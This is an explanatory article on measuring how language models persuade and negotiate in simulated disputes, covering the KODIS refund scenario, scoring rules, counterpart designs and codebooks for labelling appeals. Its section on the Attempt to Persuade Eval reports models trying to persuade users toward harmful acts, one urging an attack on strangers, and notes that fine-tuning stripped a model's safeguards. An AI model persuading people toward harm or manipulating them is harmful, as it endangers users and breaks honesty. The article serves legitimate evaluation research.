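# Measuring How Language Models Persuade and Negotiate by Coding Simulated Disputes

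## What is being measured, and why transcripts are coded

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or chooses without forcing them, by giving them something to respond to, such as a reason or a worry. Negotiation means reaching an agreement that both sides accept. People mostly do the two together, but either can happen alone. A shopper can accept a price and still think it unfair, and someone can talk a friend out of a conspiracy theory without negotiating anything. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do both. To study how, evaluators put a model in a simulated dispute, a role-play with assigned roles, goals and payoffs, and then label what the model said by the kind of persuasion it used.

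In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) define persuasion a little more tightly, as influence that works through a person's thinking or decision-making and that the person could in principle resist. In their account, rational persuasion uses reasons and evidence openly. Manipulation works covertly by exploiting weak points in how a person decides, and deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. They concede that there may be no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation, since a speaker who picks only the convenient facts is doing some of each. This makes labelling transcripts awkward. A seller who writes that she lost a week's sleep over a bad review is making an emotional appeal whether or not the claim is true, so that label doesn't show whether she is honest.

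### A refund dispute, with numbers

Hale, Kim and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, define a dispute as what arises when one party makes a claim and the other rejects it, as when a customer demands a refund and the shop owner refuses. Parties to an ordinary deal consider what they could gain from a new arrangement, while parties to a dispute are responding to a perceived wrong and weighing what they would lose by ending an existing relationship. The same words can have different effects in the two settings. Hale and colleagues cite earlier findings that showing anger promotes compromise in negotiation but can provoke retaliation in a dispute, so a study of models haggling over a used car may be of little use for judging a model that handles complaints.

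Hale and colleagues analyse disputes from KODIS, a collection of role-played quarrels between people recruited online. The buyer believes they ordered a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey and got a generic one. The seller believes the listing never promised a Bryant jersey and has refused a refund. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They have to settle the refund, the two reviews and the apologies.

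Suppose, with invented figures, that the jersey in that case cost $80. If the talks fail, the buyer will complain to the card company. Allowing for the chance of failure and the effort involved, that option is worth about $30 to the buyer. This is the buyer's fallback, meaning what a party gets if there is no agreement. The seller's fallback is a loss of about $45, counting the chance of losing the card complaint, the bank's fee and an afternoon of paperwork. Any refund between $30 and $45 therefore leaves both sides better off than having no agreement. Choosing an amount in that range is dividing value, because every dollar the buyer gains is a dollar the seller loses.

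Now suppose that removing the buyer's review is worth $30 to the seller, and that keeping it up is worth $5 to the buyer. If the deal includes removal, the buyer needs at least $35 and the seller will pay up to $75, so the room for agreement grows from $15 to $40. The extra $25 is created value, which comes from trading something that one side cares about more than the other does. If the talks end without agreement, which is called an impasse, each side is left with its fallback and neither gets any of the $40.

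The human participants in KODIS could earn a substantial bonus by agreeing, but many of their disputes still escalated and ended in impasse.

### From scenario to score

An appeal is a means of persuasion that a reader can point to in a text, and four kinds matter here. A logical appeal (logos) gives reasons, evidence or consequences, as when the buyer points out that the listing includes Bryant's name but the shirt does not. An emotional appeal (pathos) tries to make the listener feel something, for instance by asking the seller to imagine opening the parcel. A credibility appeal (ethos) gives grounds for trusting the speaker or a source the speaker cites, such as nine years on the site without a complaint. A storytelling appeal recounts events that happened to someone, such as a nephew unwrapping the wrong jersey at a birthday party.

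The method then runs in this order:

1. The evaluator writes a scenario, which fixes the roles, what each side believes happened, and what each possible settlement is worth to it.
2. The model under test plays one side against a counterpart (another model, a script or a person), and the evaluator keeps the transcript.
3. The evaluator cuts the transcript into units. A unit might be a sentence or a whole turn.
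4. A coder reads each unit and labels it by the rules in a codebook, the written set of definitions. The coder may be a person or a second language model, in which case researchers speak of an LLM judge.
5. The evaluator counts the labels. If a model playing the buyer spoke 20 sentences, of which ten were logical appeals, four emotional, one a credibility appeal and five none of these, its strategy profile is 50% logical, 20% emotional, 5% credibility and 0% storytelling.
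6. The evaluator sets that profile beside an outcome score, a number for what the negotiation produced, such as the refund won or the joint gain.

If step 6 already includes a refund amount, why go through steps 1 to 5 instead of just comparing refunds?

Transcripts are coded because very different conversations can end at the same refund. Three buyers might each settle for $60 and take down their review. One sent a screenshot of the listing. Another threatened to flood the seller's page with complaints from fake accounts. The third had said almost nothing when the seller, whose instructions stressed the importance of reviews, offered $60. An outcome score rates all three the same, but a company choosing a model to talk to its customers would want the first and be alarmed by the second, and the third conversation shows almost nothing about the model's abilities. A model can also argue well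 and still get little because its counterpart had a strong fallback or orders not to concede.

The text of a dispute also appears to contain signs of its outcome that a language model can detect. Hale and colleagues gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, the KODIS conversations one exchange at a time and asked it to rate from one to ten how badly each needed a mediator. Over 1,782 disputes between people, its average rating was 5.51 for those that ended in impasse and 3.16 for those that the parties resolved. The averages include late exchanges, when a breakdown may already be obvious, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast made from the opening messages.

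Still, the transcript does not record causes. The coder can see that the seller gave way after the buyer sent a screenshot, but the seller may have done so for some other reason.

### What a model can do, tends to do, and was told to do

Suppose the coder finds that a model playing the buyer made the seller feel guilty in a third of its sentences. This might show that the model can write such sentences (capability), that it tends to write them without being asked (propensity), or that it was following an instruction. The sentences could be identical in all three cases.

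Jones and Bergen give a similar list of ways a model might come to produce persuasive text. Its training data may have included such text, its developers may have rewarded it for persuading, or the prompt may have included an instruction to persuade. They like this description partly because it avoids saying that a model *intends* to persuade. Researchers disagree about whether language models have intentions at all, and a coder cannot settle that from the transcript alone.

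King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes nine Google DeepMind studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers measured efficacy, which is whether the AI changed people's minds, separately from propensity, which is how often it tried manipulative tactics. To measure propensity, they counted tactics in transcripts of runs where they had explicitly told the model to manipulate and runs where they had not. The models manipulated most when told to. Efficacy in one domain did not predict efficacy in another, and the AI was least effective on health topics. King adds that behaviour in a controlled study does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

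Simulated disputes make the distinction harder to keep because the scenario always contains an instruction, such as to play a buyer who wants a refund. The scenario usually sets the goal but leaves the means open, so a strategy profile can capture only which appeals the model tends to choose when pursuing an assigned goal. An evaluator could learn more by running the same dispute under several prompts, including one that asks only for a fair settlement, and comparing the profiles. Capability needs a separate test. A model that tells no stories in fifty disputes may still be able to tell them, and an evaluator can check by asking it for one. A successful result would show only that the model can produce the appeal. Measuring persuasive capacity, which is how far a model can change beliefs or choices when it tries to, also requires a listener whose beliefs or choices could change.

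### Counting attempts: the Attempt to Persuade Eval

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), a benchmark that measures attempts to persuade, regardless of whether they succeed. It defines an attempt as any content with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. Because the goal need only be apparent, the definition avoids the question of intention.

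APE uses three models. The persuader is the model under test and is prompted to convince the user of a statement. The persuadee simulates a doubtful user, whose initial belief in the statement is set at random between 0 and 20 out of 100. After each of the persuader's messages, an evaluator model outside the conversation reads the transcript so far and judges whether the latest message is an attempt to persuade. This is a very simple form of transcript coding, in which the unit is the turn, the coder is an LLM judge and the only label is yes or no. Kowal and colleagues checked the evaluator against human annotators and found high agreement.

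They ignore success partly for practical reasons. It would be unethical to test on real people whether a model is good at recruiting for a terrorist group, and a simulated user changing its mind is poor evidence that a human would. They also argue that an attempt that fails on one listener may work on another, and that even a very low success rate would be bad on the worst topics.

*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 600 topics in six categories, from plain facts to clearly criminal acts. Every model attempted persuasion on the benign topics, and many also did so on the harmful ones. GPT-4o-mini tried to convince a user to attack strangers in a crowd with a wrench. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still attempted persuasion in around 30% of cases on the most ethically fraught topics. GPT-4o refused on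 10% to 40% of the clearly harmful topics, but almost never refused after the researchers fine-tuned it to remove its safeguards. The researchers reported their findings on Gemini 2.5 Pro to Google, and a later version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to attempt persuasion on extreme topics. All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages describe past systems more than current ones.

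Kowal and colleagues say they measure a model's propensity to persuade, but in one prompt they tell the model to persuade "as if your life depends on it." If the model then persuades, this shows that it will follow such an order, not that it would start persuading people without being told to. The result is still useful if the concern is misuse.

### Where developers' safety frameworks stand

The leading developers publish frameworks that state which dangers they test for and what they will do about them, but they disagree about persuasion.

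The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a separate risk, alongside cybersecurity, weapons threats and model autonomy. OpenAI stopped doing so in its revision of 15 April 2025, announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation a critical risk. OpenAI's reasoning was that persuasion calls for solutions at the level of systems or society and does not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi quotes and rejects this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

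Regulation has since brought the subject back under the name "harmful manipulation". This is one of four systemic risks that signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must always identify, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how it meets such rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach. In the new document, OpenAI describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour and gives election interference as one example. It sets capability tiers for the other three risks but not for this one, calls its approach exploratory, and expects monitoring after release to be more useful than testing beforehand. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting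 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework for reasons related to cyberattacks.

Anthropic likewise keeps a voluntary policy and a compliance document. The voluntary one, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, has no threshold for persuasion. It covers manipulation under misalignment. Once models have enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage, a developer should argue that they won't, and may support that argument with evidence that they lack the propensity to deceive or manipulate users. Anthropic did not list manipulation among the risks when it announced its compliance framework in December 2025, but had included it in the list on its transparency page by 23 July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also said on that page that the framework sets out tiers for evaluating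 a model's capabilities against the listed risks.

Google's main safety framework, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026 version), includes a capability threshold for harmful manipulation that Google labels exploratory. A model reaches the threshold when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result. Counts of manipulative tactics bear fairly directly on the evidence about propensity that Anthropic asks for, but Google's threshold concerns effects on people. Testing for those effects requires measuring what people believe and do before and after they talk to the model, which a simulated dispute between two language models cannot do.

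## Setting up a simulated dispute

The scenario determines much of what a coder will later find in the transcript. If the story gives the buyer a sick nephew, the buyer can appeal to pity. Without that detail, a model would have to invent a reason for pity. The jersey dispute is a good one to examine because *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) includes the instructions that each side read.

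### The story and the points

The buyer and seller read different accounts of the dispute, though both accounts give the reader a near-spotless reputation to defend. In the buyer's account, the jersey was a $75 present for a terminally ill nephew who is a huge Kobe Bryant fan. The buyer also reads that the seller has since removed Bryant's name from the web page, says that all sales are final, and has posted a review calling the buyer a "SMARTASS, SLANDERER and a FRAUD." In the seller's account, another seller has already had trouble with this customer, the complaint looks like an attempt to extort a lower price, and the buyer has publicly called the seller a "LIAR AND A CROOK."

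Neither side can prove what the page used to say, so they can keep arguing about it. The story also gives them material for every kind of appeal: the listing for logic, the clean record for credibility, and the nephew for emotion and storytelling. A model that mentions the nephew in every message may favour emotional appeals in general, or it may just be using the most striking fact in its instructions. Rerunning the dispute without the nephew would help show which.

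Each participant then divides 100 points among four goals, and the split affects their pay. Many negotiation studies give every player a fixed table of payoffs instead. Hale and colleagues let people choose because they wanted to leave room for cultural differences in what people care about. They also asked for a one-sentence reason. One participant wanted to keep a bad review up because they considered the other party a crook who would defraud others.

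Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, reused the scenario with people as sellers and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the buyer. They give the average split for each role:

| Goal | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Refund (the buyer wants it, the seller wants to avoid it) | 57 | 38.9 |
| The other side removes its review | 16 | 30.3 |
| Keeping one's own review up | 14 | 15.7 |
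| Receiving a formal apology | 13 | 15.1 |

To score a deal, the researchers multiply the points on each goal by how fully the deal achieves it (1 for yes, 0 for no, 0.5 for a partial refund) and add up the results. If two people with exactly these splits agree on a partial refund and the removal of both reviews, the buyer scores 28.5 + 16 = 44.5 and the seller 19.45 + 30.3 = 49.75. If they also exchange apologies, the buyer rises to 57.5 and the seller to almost 65, because each gains points for receiving an apology and loses none for making one. An angry person may still refuse to apologise. A model that has the scoring rule in its prompt and apologises at once could be doing so to raise its score rather than out of tact.

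The more the two sides' priorities differ, the more they can gain by trading. Hale and colleagues measure this as *integrative potential*, which is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists of points. Cosine similarity is 1 when the lists are proportional to each other and 0 when they put all their weight on different issues. If the buyer cares only about the refund and the seller only about removing the buyer's review, the potential is 1 and both can have everything they want. For the average pair in the table, it is about 0.08 because both sides put most weight on the refund.

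A model has no stake in a disputed jersey unless its prompt specifies one. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, had models play both sides of the KODIS dispute and sampled their priorities to match the distribution among people. Some models then bargained in ways that didn't fit these priorities. People's priorities can also change during a dispute. When Hale and Gratch asked participants to restate their preferences afterward, the average correlation with the earlier ranking was only 0.58. A low score could therefore mean that a negotiator lost on the issues they cared about, or that they had stopped caring about them.

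### Fallbacks, turn limits and the record of the deal

A perfect score in KODIS earned a $3 bonus on top of $3.50 for taking part, and a walk-away paid each side $0.70. A walk-away was therefore worth about 23 points, and a participant who cared only about money should have refused any deal worth less. In a dialogue that Hale and colleagues print as an example of hostility, the seller makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, in which both reviews come down with no refund and no apology. For a buyer with the average split, this is worth 16 points, or 48 cents. The two trade insults and the dispute ends in a walk-away, which also paid such a buyer 22 cents more than accepting the offer would have.

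Hale and Gratch changed the rule so that a walk-away earned no bonus, and under their rule the same offer is worth taking. Readers can't tell a stubborn negotiator from a sensible one unless the evaluator reports the fallback. Some published games have no fallback. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) adapts games from four existing benchmarks by adding a formula for what each outcome is worth, including no agreement. It also deletes the scripted opening messages so that the agent has to write its own. Otherwise, the strategy profile would include words the model never chose. It leaves out a resource-trading game in which models nearly always agreed on the same one-for-one swap.

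In KODIS, the two sides take turns and must exchange eight messages before either can make a formal offer or leave. This minimum guarantees enough text to study, but two people who would have settled after four messages have to keep talking, and a coder will label the padding along with the rest. Simulations between models usually need a maximum as well, since two models might otherwise exchange polite messages indefinitely.

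Chat messages can leave the terms of a deal unclear. "Fine, I'll sort out the refund" might be a promise of $75 or a way of ending an unpleasant conversation. KODIS participants therefore enter the final terms in a menu, issue by issue, and the other side accepts, rejects or counters. *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024) instead uses written rules. A deal that leaves any issue open earns nothing, and players may not invent issues or offer side payments. KODIS has no such rules for the chat, and participants often discuss terms that aren't on the menu. In Hale and Gratch's transcripts, a seller offers a full refund if the buyer returns the jersey, and an AI mediator suggests a 20% store credit. The menu has no entry for a return or store credit, so the outcome score won't reflect a concession that a coder can see in the transcript.

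### A corpus designed to provoke anger

Hale and colleagues recruited 4,061 participants from more than 75 countries between November 2023 and June 2024 through Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks. Americans made up 826 of the roughly 1,300 pairs in which both people came from the same country. Anyone who waited seven minutes without finding a partner played against GPT-4. The researchers implied that this partner was human and told participants the truth afterwards.

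Participants also answered questions before and after the dispute. Beforehand, they described their background, their willingness to take risks and their culture's attitudes to honour and reputation, and said how much of the bonus they expected to keep. Afterwards, they guessed the other side's priorities, reported which tactics each side had used, and rated the deal itself, the fairness of the process, how they felt about themselves, and their willingness to deal with the same person again. An evaluator can therefore compare a coder's labels with what the speaker and the listener each thought was happening. Simulations between two models have no equivalent to these reports, although a model will fill in a questionnaire if asked.

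The researchers designed the KODIS scenario to provoke anger. One of them, an expert in dispute resolution, helped write it to arouse strong feelings and entrenched positions within ethical limits. They were testing a theory that some cultures treat a person's worth as inherent, while others treat it as something to defend against insult or something that others confer. The scenario's two insulting public reviews put that worth at stake. The researchers also wanted to study escalation, which requires disputes that can fail. About 18% of KODIS dialogues ended in impasse, compared with 3.5% in CaSiNo, an earlier collection in which people bargain over camping supplies. In the disputes that failed, buyers tended to start angry and sellers responded with anger, which sellers mostly didn't do in the disputes that settled.

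An evaluator's results depend on the scenario as well as the model. A model that makes many emotional appeals in a quarrel over a dying child's present might make almost none in a dispute about an invoice. Hale and colleagues warn against generalising from a single artificial dispute between anonymous, paid strangers. A comparison may also use far fewer human dialogues than the corpus contains. Kwon and colleagues and *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) both compared models with the 248 human dialogues that had complete personality data for both participants.

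### Four kinds of counterpart

The easiest counterpart to set up is a copy of the model under test. Kwon and colleagues ran 250 disputes this way for each of four models. This design shows how a model behaves when it deals only with copies of itself, and it works well for comparing two prompts on the same model. It can't show which side was responsible for the result. In their study, Gemini 2.0 Flash walked away from about half its disputes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from almost none, but changing the model changed both the buyer and the seller. Self-play also can't show whether a model is good at winning value from others, because every dollar the buyer wins comes from the same model playing the seller.

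Pairing different agents fixes this, and a tournament does so thoroughly. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited people to write prompts for negotiating agents and had every agent play every other, for about 120,000 negotiations. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini and differed only in their prompts, but the design would work equally well for comparing models. The ranking depends on which agents enter. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals but got less value from them, so warm agents should rank higher when many of their opponents are quick to walk away. A tournament also makes it hard to tell why an agent lost. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, object that when the counterpart is another language model, its exact goals and decision process are unknown, so the result reflects both the tested agent's skill and its opponent's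 quirks.

Their alternative is a counterpart that follows published rules. TERMS-Bench is a negotiation over a single price. The counterpart has a private limit (the worst price it will take), a level of urgency and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The tested model sees none of these, but the evaluator sees them all. In each round:

1. If the model's offer is within the counterpart's limit, the counterpart accepts with a probability that rises as the price improves, as its own urgency increases and as the deadline approaches.
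2. If the offer is beyond the limit, it never accepts, and after a grace period it may walk away.
3. Otherwise it makes a counter-offer by moving some fraction of the way from its last price towards its limit, with a little random noise. A seller whose last price was $100 and whose limit is $60 would go to about $90 if the fraction were a quarter.
4. A language model, GPT-5.2, then puts the move into words. It cannot change the price or the decision.

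The counterpart comes in six versions. Four combine two settings. One sets whether the counterpart responds mainly to its own private situation or to the tested model's behavior, and the other sets whether its messages reveal its stance. The remaining two versions add noisy prices or hardball pressure. Some episodes have room for a deal, some add time pressure on the counterpart, and some have no price that both sides could accept, so the right choice is to leave without a deal.

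This revealed differences that deal rates don't show. Twelve of the 13 models closed more than 93% of the feasible deals. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed the most, 99.9%, but captured only 52% of the available value, while Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69%. The other model, the much older GPT-4o-mini, did worse than a simple rule that gives up 1% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer. When Zhang and colleagues replayed episodes with the counterpart's private details revealed, GPT-4o-mini hardly improved, which suggests that it had trouble acting on information rather than working it out.

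TERMS-Bench, though, can test only whether the counterpart's words persuade the tested model, not the reverse. The counterpart's rules for accepting, leaving and countering depend on prices, time, the private details and how the tested model has been conceding, but not on the quality of what the model writes. A moving account of a nephew's birthday gets the same response as a bare number if the price is the same. The counterpart's words do appear to affect the tested model, since all 13 models captured less value when the messages contained informative cues. Zhang and colleagues suggest that warm messages led the models to concede too much. An evaluator could add a rule that made the counterpart yield to emotional appeals, but the results would then only reflect the evaluator's own assumption about which appeals work.

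Testing what persuades people requires human counterparts, because a simulated listener may not yield to the same words. But people are expensive to recruit, differ from one another, get better with practice, and may behave differently if they suspect they are talking to a machine. Vaccaro and colleagues estimated that ranking their roughly 200 agents reliably would take at least 100 conversations with people per agent, or about 20,000 in total. They recruited 259 people and collected 1,550 conversations. A compromise is to have the same model play one side of every dispute. Hale and Gratch had GPT-4o play the buyer, partly because many human buyers in KODIS show no anger and the researchers wanted disputes that would call for a mediator. This also gave the human sellers a more uniform opponent, though its messages still varied between conversations.

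### Adding a mediator or a judge

Some simulations add a mediator. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentMediation, in which language models play the mediator and the parties to a dispute. It uses 330 real civil disputes from a database that China's Supreme People's Court released. The mediator opens the session, the parties state their claims, and the mediator proposes a solution based on the facts and the law. The parties then bargain for up to five rounds, and the mediator issues a final proposal. The mediation succeeds only if every party accepts it.

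Chen and colleagues ran more than 14,000 mediations, varying one thing at a time. With no instructions about style, 82% succeeded. When they told one party to compete, meaning to put its own interests first and often dominate others, the rate fell to 29%, and when they told all parties to compete, it fell to 11%. Telling everyone to compromise raised it to 99%. They interpret this as group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded groups to become more extreme, but the simpler explanation is that the models followed their instructions. Rewriting a case to emphasise one party's misconduct also lowered the success rate, to 36%. If an evaluator tests two models on different stories, any difference in their results may therefore come from the stories.

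To check realism, legal experts compared simulated mediations of 20 disputes with human versions and rated them equal on most counts. Because real mediations are confidential, the human versions were reconstructions by other experts. The ratings are therefore better evidence that the simulations look plausible to lawyers than that they match real mediations. The mediator also complicates the coding of appeals. If the seller concedes after the mediator proposes a partial refund, the buyer's appeals may have had little influence on the concession.

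Adding a judge changes the task more, because the speaker no longer needs the opponent's agreement. In *Strategic Persuasion with Trait-Conditioned Multi-Agent Systems for Iterative Legal Argumentation*, Siedler (2026) built a Strategic Courtroom Framework in which prosecution and defence argue ten invented cases, from shoplifting to medical malpractice. Each agent has one or more of nine traits, such as charismatic, quantitative, folksy or provocative. Choosing three of the nine gives 84 possible teams. The sides make opening statements, argue each legal issue for a set number of rounds and summarise their case. A judge reads the summaries and returns a verdict with a confidence score. In more than 7,000 trials with DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, the quantitative and charismatic traits appeared most consistently in the successful set-ups.

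Unlike in TERMS-Bench, language can change the result here. But in each experiment the judge was the same model as the advocates, and Siedler acknowledges that it may favour phrasing like its own. The prompt also described the judge as fair and ethical, and the judge read a summary that may have lost much of the original rhetoric. The results therefore show only which traits persuade one model under one description of how a judge should behave.

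### Controls for a fair test

Without a mediator, 54% of Hale and Gratch's disputes ended in a walk-away, three times the rate in KODIS. Both studies used the same story, but in Hale and Gratch's the buyer was always an AI, walking away earned nothing, and the participants were different. Any of these differences could have raised the rate, and the comparison doesn't show which one did. Likewise, an evaluator who compares two models while other parts of the set-up also change can't tell which change affected the results.

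**Swapping roles.** The two sides of a dispute are rarely equal. In Siedler's results, the best prosecution set-up won 63.8% of its trials and the best defence set-up 37.5%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro arguing both sides. If one model is tested only as prosecutor and another only as defender, the first will probably look more persuasive even if they are equally good. The buyer in KODIS usually speaks first and has the nephew, so a model that always plays the buyer would probably show a more emotional profile. Each model should play both roles equally often, and speak first as often as second. Zhang and colleagues did this by running 25 episodes for each combination of role, first speaker, counterpart and episode type.

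**Repeating runs.** A model that settles 80% of its disputes in the long run could easily settle anywhere from 13 to 19 in a batch of 20. Vaccaro and colleagues resampled their early results and found that they needed 100 to 200 negotiations per agent for the same agent to rank first at least 95% of the time. Siedler found that re-evaluating identical cases reversed 23% of the verdicts after one round of argument and 8% after three. Repetition helps only if something varies, and a model on its most predictable setting may write almost the same dialogue every time. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran each model once through the same 1,800 episodes, varying the prices, counterparts and random draws between episodes.

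Each model should face every counterpart under every condition. If one model meets only pliable opponents and another only hostile ones, their scores can't be compared. Siedler reports that agents with two traits earn higher ratings than agents with one. In his summary tables, however, every one-trait set-up ran on DeepSeek-R1 and every two-trait set-up on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The one-trait runs and the DeepSeek-R1 runs are the same runs, so both have an average prosecution rating of 1,693.3. The higher ratings may come from the second trait or from Gemini. A full crossing takes many conversations. Ten models that each meet the other nine in both roles, with 100 repeats, need 9,000.

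**Controlling length.** Models differ in how long they talk. Among the four that Kwon and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash took the most rounds, 11.6 on average, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the fewest. If one model makes six emotional appeals in 30 sentences and another makes four in ten, the first has the higher count but the second has twice the rate (40% against 20%). Length can still affect rates, because people (and probably models) argue at the start of a dispute and sort out details at the end, and a longer conversation may have more of either. Evaluators can give every run the same number of turns, or compare only as many opening turns as the shortest run has. With a hard limit, though, a party that knows time is short may concede sooner.

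**Reporting whether the prompt named the appeals.** Siedler's prompt lists each agent's traits, and he defines the charismatic trait as appealing to the audience's emotions and rapport. If a coder finds emotional appeals, this confirms that the model followed its prompt but is little evidence of what it would do by itself. Less obvious wording can have the same effect. The KODIS instructions call the participant a "mistreated buyer", and Kwon and colleagues gave their models personality adjectives, either of which could make a model sound more aggrieved or more agreeable. An evaluator who wants to know what a model does unprompted should leave such words out, and should publish the complete prompt either way.

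## Sorting sentences into logical, emotional, credibility and storytelling appeals

Once the evaluator has a transcript, a coder decides which appeal, if any, each sentence makes. Coders can disagree about a sentence such as "I've sold shirts for twelve years and nobody has ever complained", which one may read as evidence, another as a credential and another as a story. A codebook sets rules for such cases in advance, and these rules differ considerably between research groups.

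### Three appeals from Aristotle and one from psychology

In *Rhetoric*, Aristotle divided persuasion through speech into three kinds. One depends on the speaker's character (ethos), one on putting the audience into a certain frame of mind (pathos), and one on "the proof, or apparent proof" that the speech contains (logos). Their modern versions are credibility, emotional and logical appeals. The phrase "apparent proof" is useful to coders because it means that a bad argument still counts as a logical appeal, such as a seller's argument that the shirt must be the right one because it cost $80.

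Aristotle excluded things that exist before anyone speaks, such as witnesses and written contracts, from his three kinds of appeal because a speaker only has to use them. By that rule, a screenshot of the listing would not count as any of the three. Modern codebooks mostly drop this distinction. They treat a document as evidence, and so as part of a logical appeal, and their credibility label covers citing someone else's good reputation as well as the speaker's own character.

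Aristotle had no separate category for stories. He treated a past case as an example, which made it a form of proof. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), by the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock, gives a reason for treating stories separately. It proposes that stories change beliefs through narrative transportation, in which a reader becomes absorbed, pictures the scene and feels for the characters. In their experiments, readers who were more absorbed held beliefs closer to those the story implied and noticed fewer false notes in it. Telling readers that the story was fact or fiction generally made no difference.

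If that is right, a story and an argument can lead to the same belief in different ways. A listener can check whether an argument's conclusion follows, but someone absorbed in a story may not be checking anything. Green and Brock's participants read whole narratives, though, and one sentence about a nephew's birthday is probably too short to absorb anyone to that degree. A storytelling label therefore records only that the speaker recounted an event, not whether the listener was absorbed in it.

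### A test for each appeal

To identify a logical appeal, the coder can try rewriting the sentence as "because of this, you should accept that". "The listing says Bryant and the shirt has no name on it, so you sent the wrong one" easily fits this form. "I want my money back" doesn't, because it gives no reason. "If you don't refund me, I'll post ten more reviews" comes closer, but it is a threat because the speaker will impose the consequence. "You'll owe the bank a fee even if you win" is a logical appeal because the buyer doesn't control the consequence.

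A sentence counts as an emotional appeal if it would plausibly make the listener feel something that helps the speaker's case, such as pity or guilt. "Imagine opening the wrong shirt in front of all your friends" is a clear example. "I'm furious" doesn't count because it only reports the speaker's own feeling. Insults don't count either. Calling the seller a thief will anger them but won't make them more likely to pay.

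A sentence counts as a credibility appeal if it gives some reason to believe the speaker or a source the speaker cites. "I've bought from this site for nine years and never asked for a refund" counts. In the hostile dialogue that Hale and colleagues print from KODIS, the buyer writes, "I know for a fact that it said it was a Kobe jersey." This sentence doesn't count, because the buyer asks to be believed without giving a reason.

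A storytelling appeal recounts a particular event that happened to a particular person, such as "He unwrapped it at his party, turned it over to look for the name and went quiet." A generalisation such as "Children get upset about the wrong present" doesn't count. "I ordered it on the third and a plain shirt came on the ninth" is harder to classify, because it recounts events that happened to someone, but nearly every complaint contains a sentence like it. If all such sentences count, the storytelling rate will mostly reflect the presence of a complaint. One workable rule is to label only events beyond the transaction itself, such as the party.

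### Ten strategies for requesting a donation

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*, applied a longer list of labels to real conversations about donating to charity. They paired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and randomly chose one of each pair to persuade the other to give part of their pay for the task to the charity Save the Children. Each participant took at least ten turns and then privately entered an amount to give. The resulting dataset, PersuasionForGood, contains 1,017 dialogues, and 54% of the people being persuaded gave something. The persuaders had read tips on different strategies, with example sentences, so how often each strategy appears partly reflects those tips.

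The researchers annotated 300 of the dialogues sentence by sentence, because about half the turns contained more than two sentences with different meanings. They based their scheme on theories of persuasion and a first look at ten conversations. Four research assistants then coded ten conversations independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the rules. After two rounds of practice on five more conversations, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.70 in every category, and each then coded alone. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

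The scheme has seven appeals and three kinds of question, which Wang and colleagues call persuasive inquiries. The last column below gives each strategy's coefficient in a logistic regression predicting whether the persuadee donated. A positive number means the strategy was associated with donating.

| Strategy | What the persuader does | Example (some shortened) | Sentences | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
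| Logical appeal | Uses reasoning and evidence | Your donation could help many young children | 325 | 0.06 |
| Emotion appeal | Tells involving stories, or arouses empathy, anger or guilt | This should make you mad and want to help | 237 | 0.03 |
| Credibility appeal | Cites credentials and the charity's impact | The charity is highly rated | 779 | −0.11 |
| Foot-in-the-door | Asks for a little first, then more | Even a small help is a lot | 134 | 0.06 |
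| Self-modelling | Offers to donate as an example to follow | I will match your donation | 150 | −0.02 |
| Personal story | Recounts someone's giving, or the good it did | My brother and I replaced birthday gifts with donations | 91 | 0.36 |
| Donation information | Explains how to donate | The money comes out of your task payment | 362 | 0.31 (significant) |
| Source-related inquiry | Asks whether the persuadee knows the charity | Have you heard of Save the Children? | 167 | 0.11 |
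| Task-related inquiry | Asks for opinions or expectations | What do you think of the charity? | 180 | −0.004 |
| Personal-related inquiry | Asks about relevant experience | Do you have kids? | 151 | 0.02 |

The remaining 1,737 of the 4,313 sentences, about 40%, were greetings, thanks, donation requests and other sentences that Wang and colleagues did not count as strategies. They excluded the request because every persuader has to make one, whatever the result.

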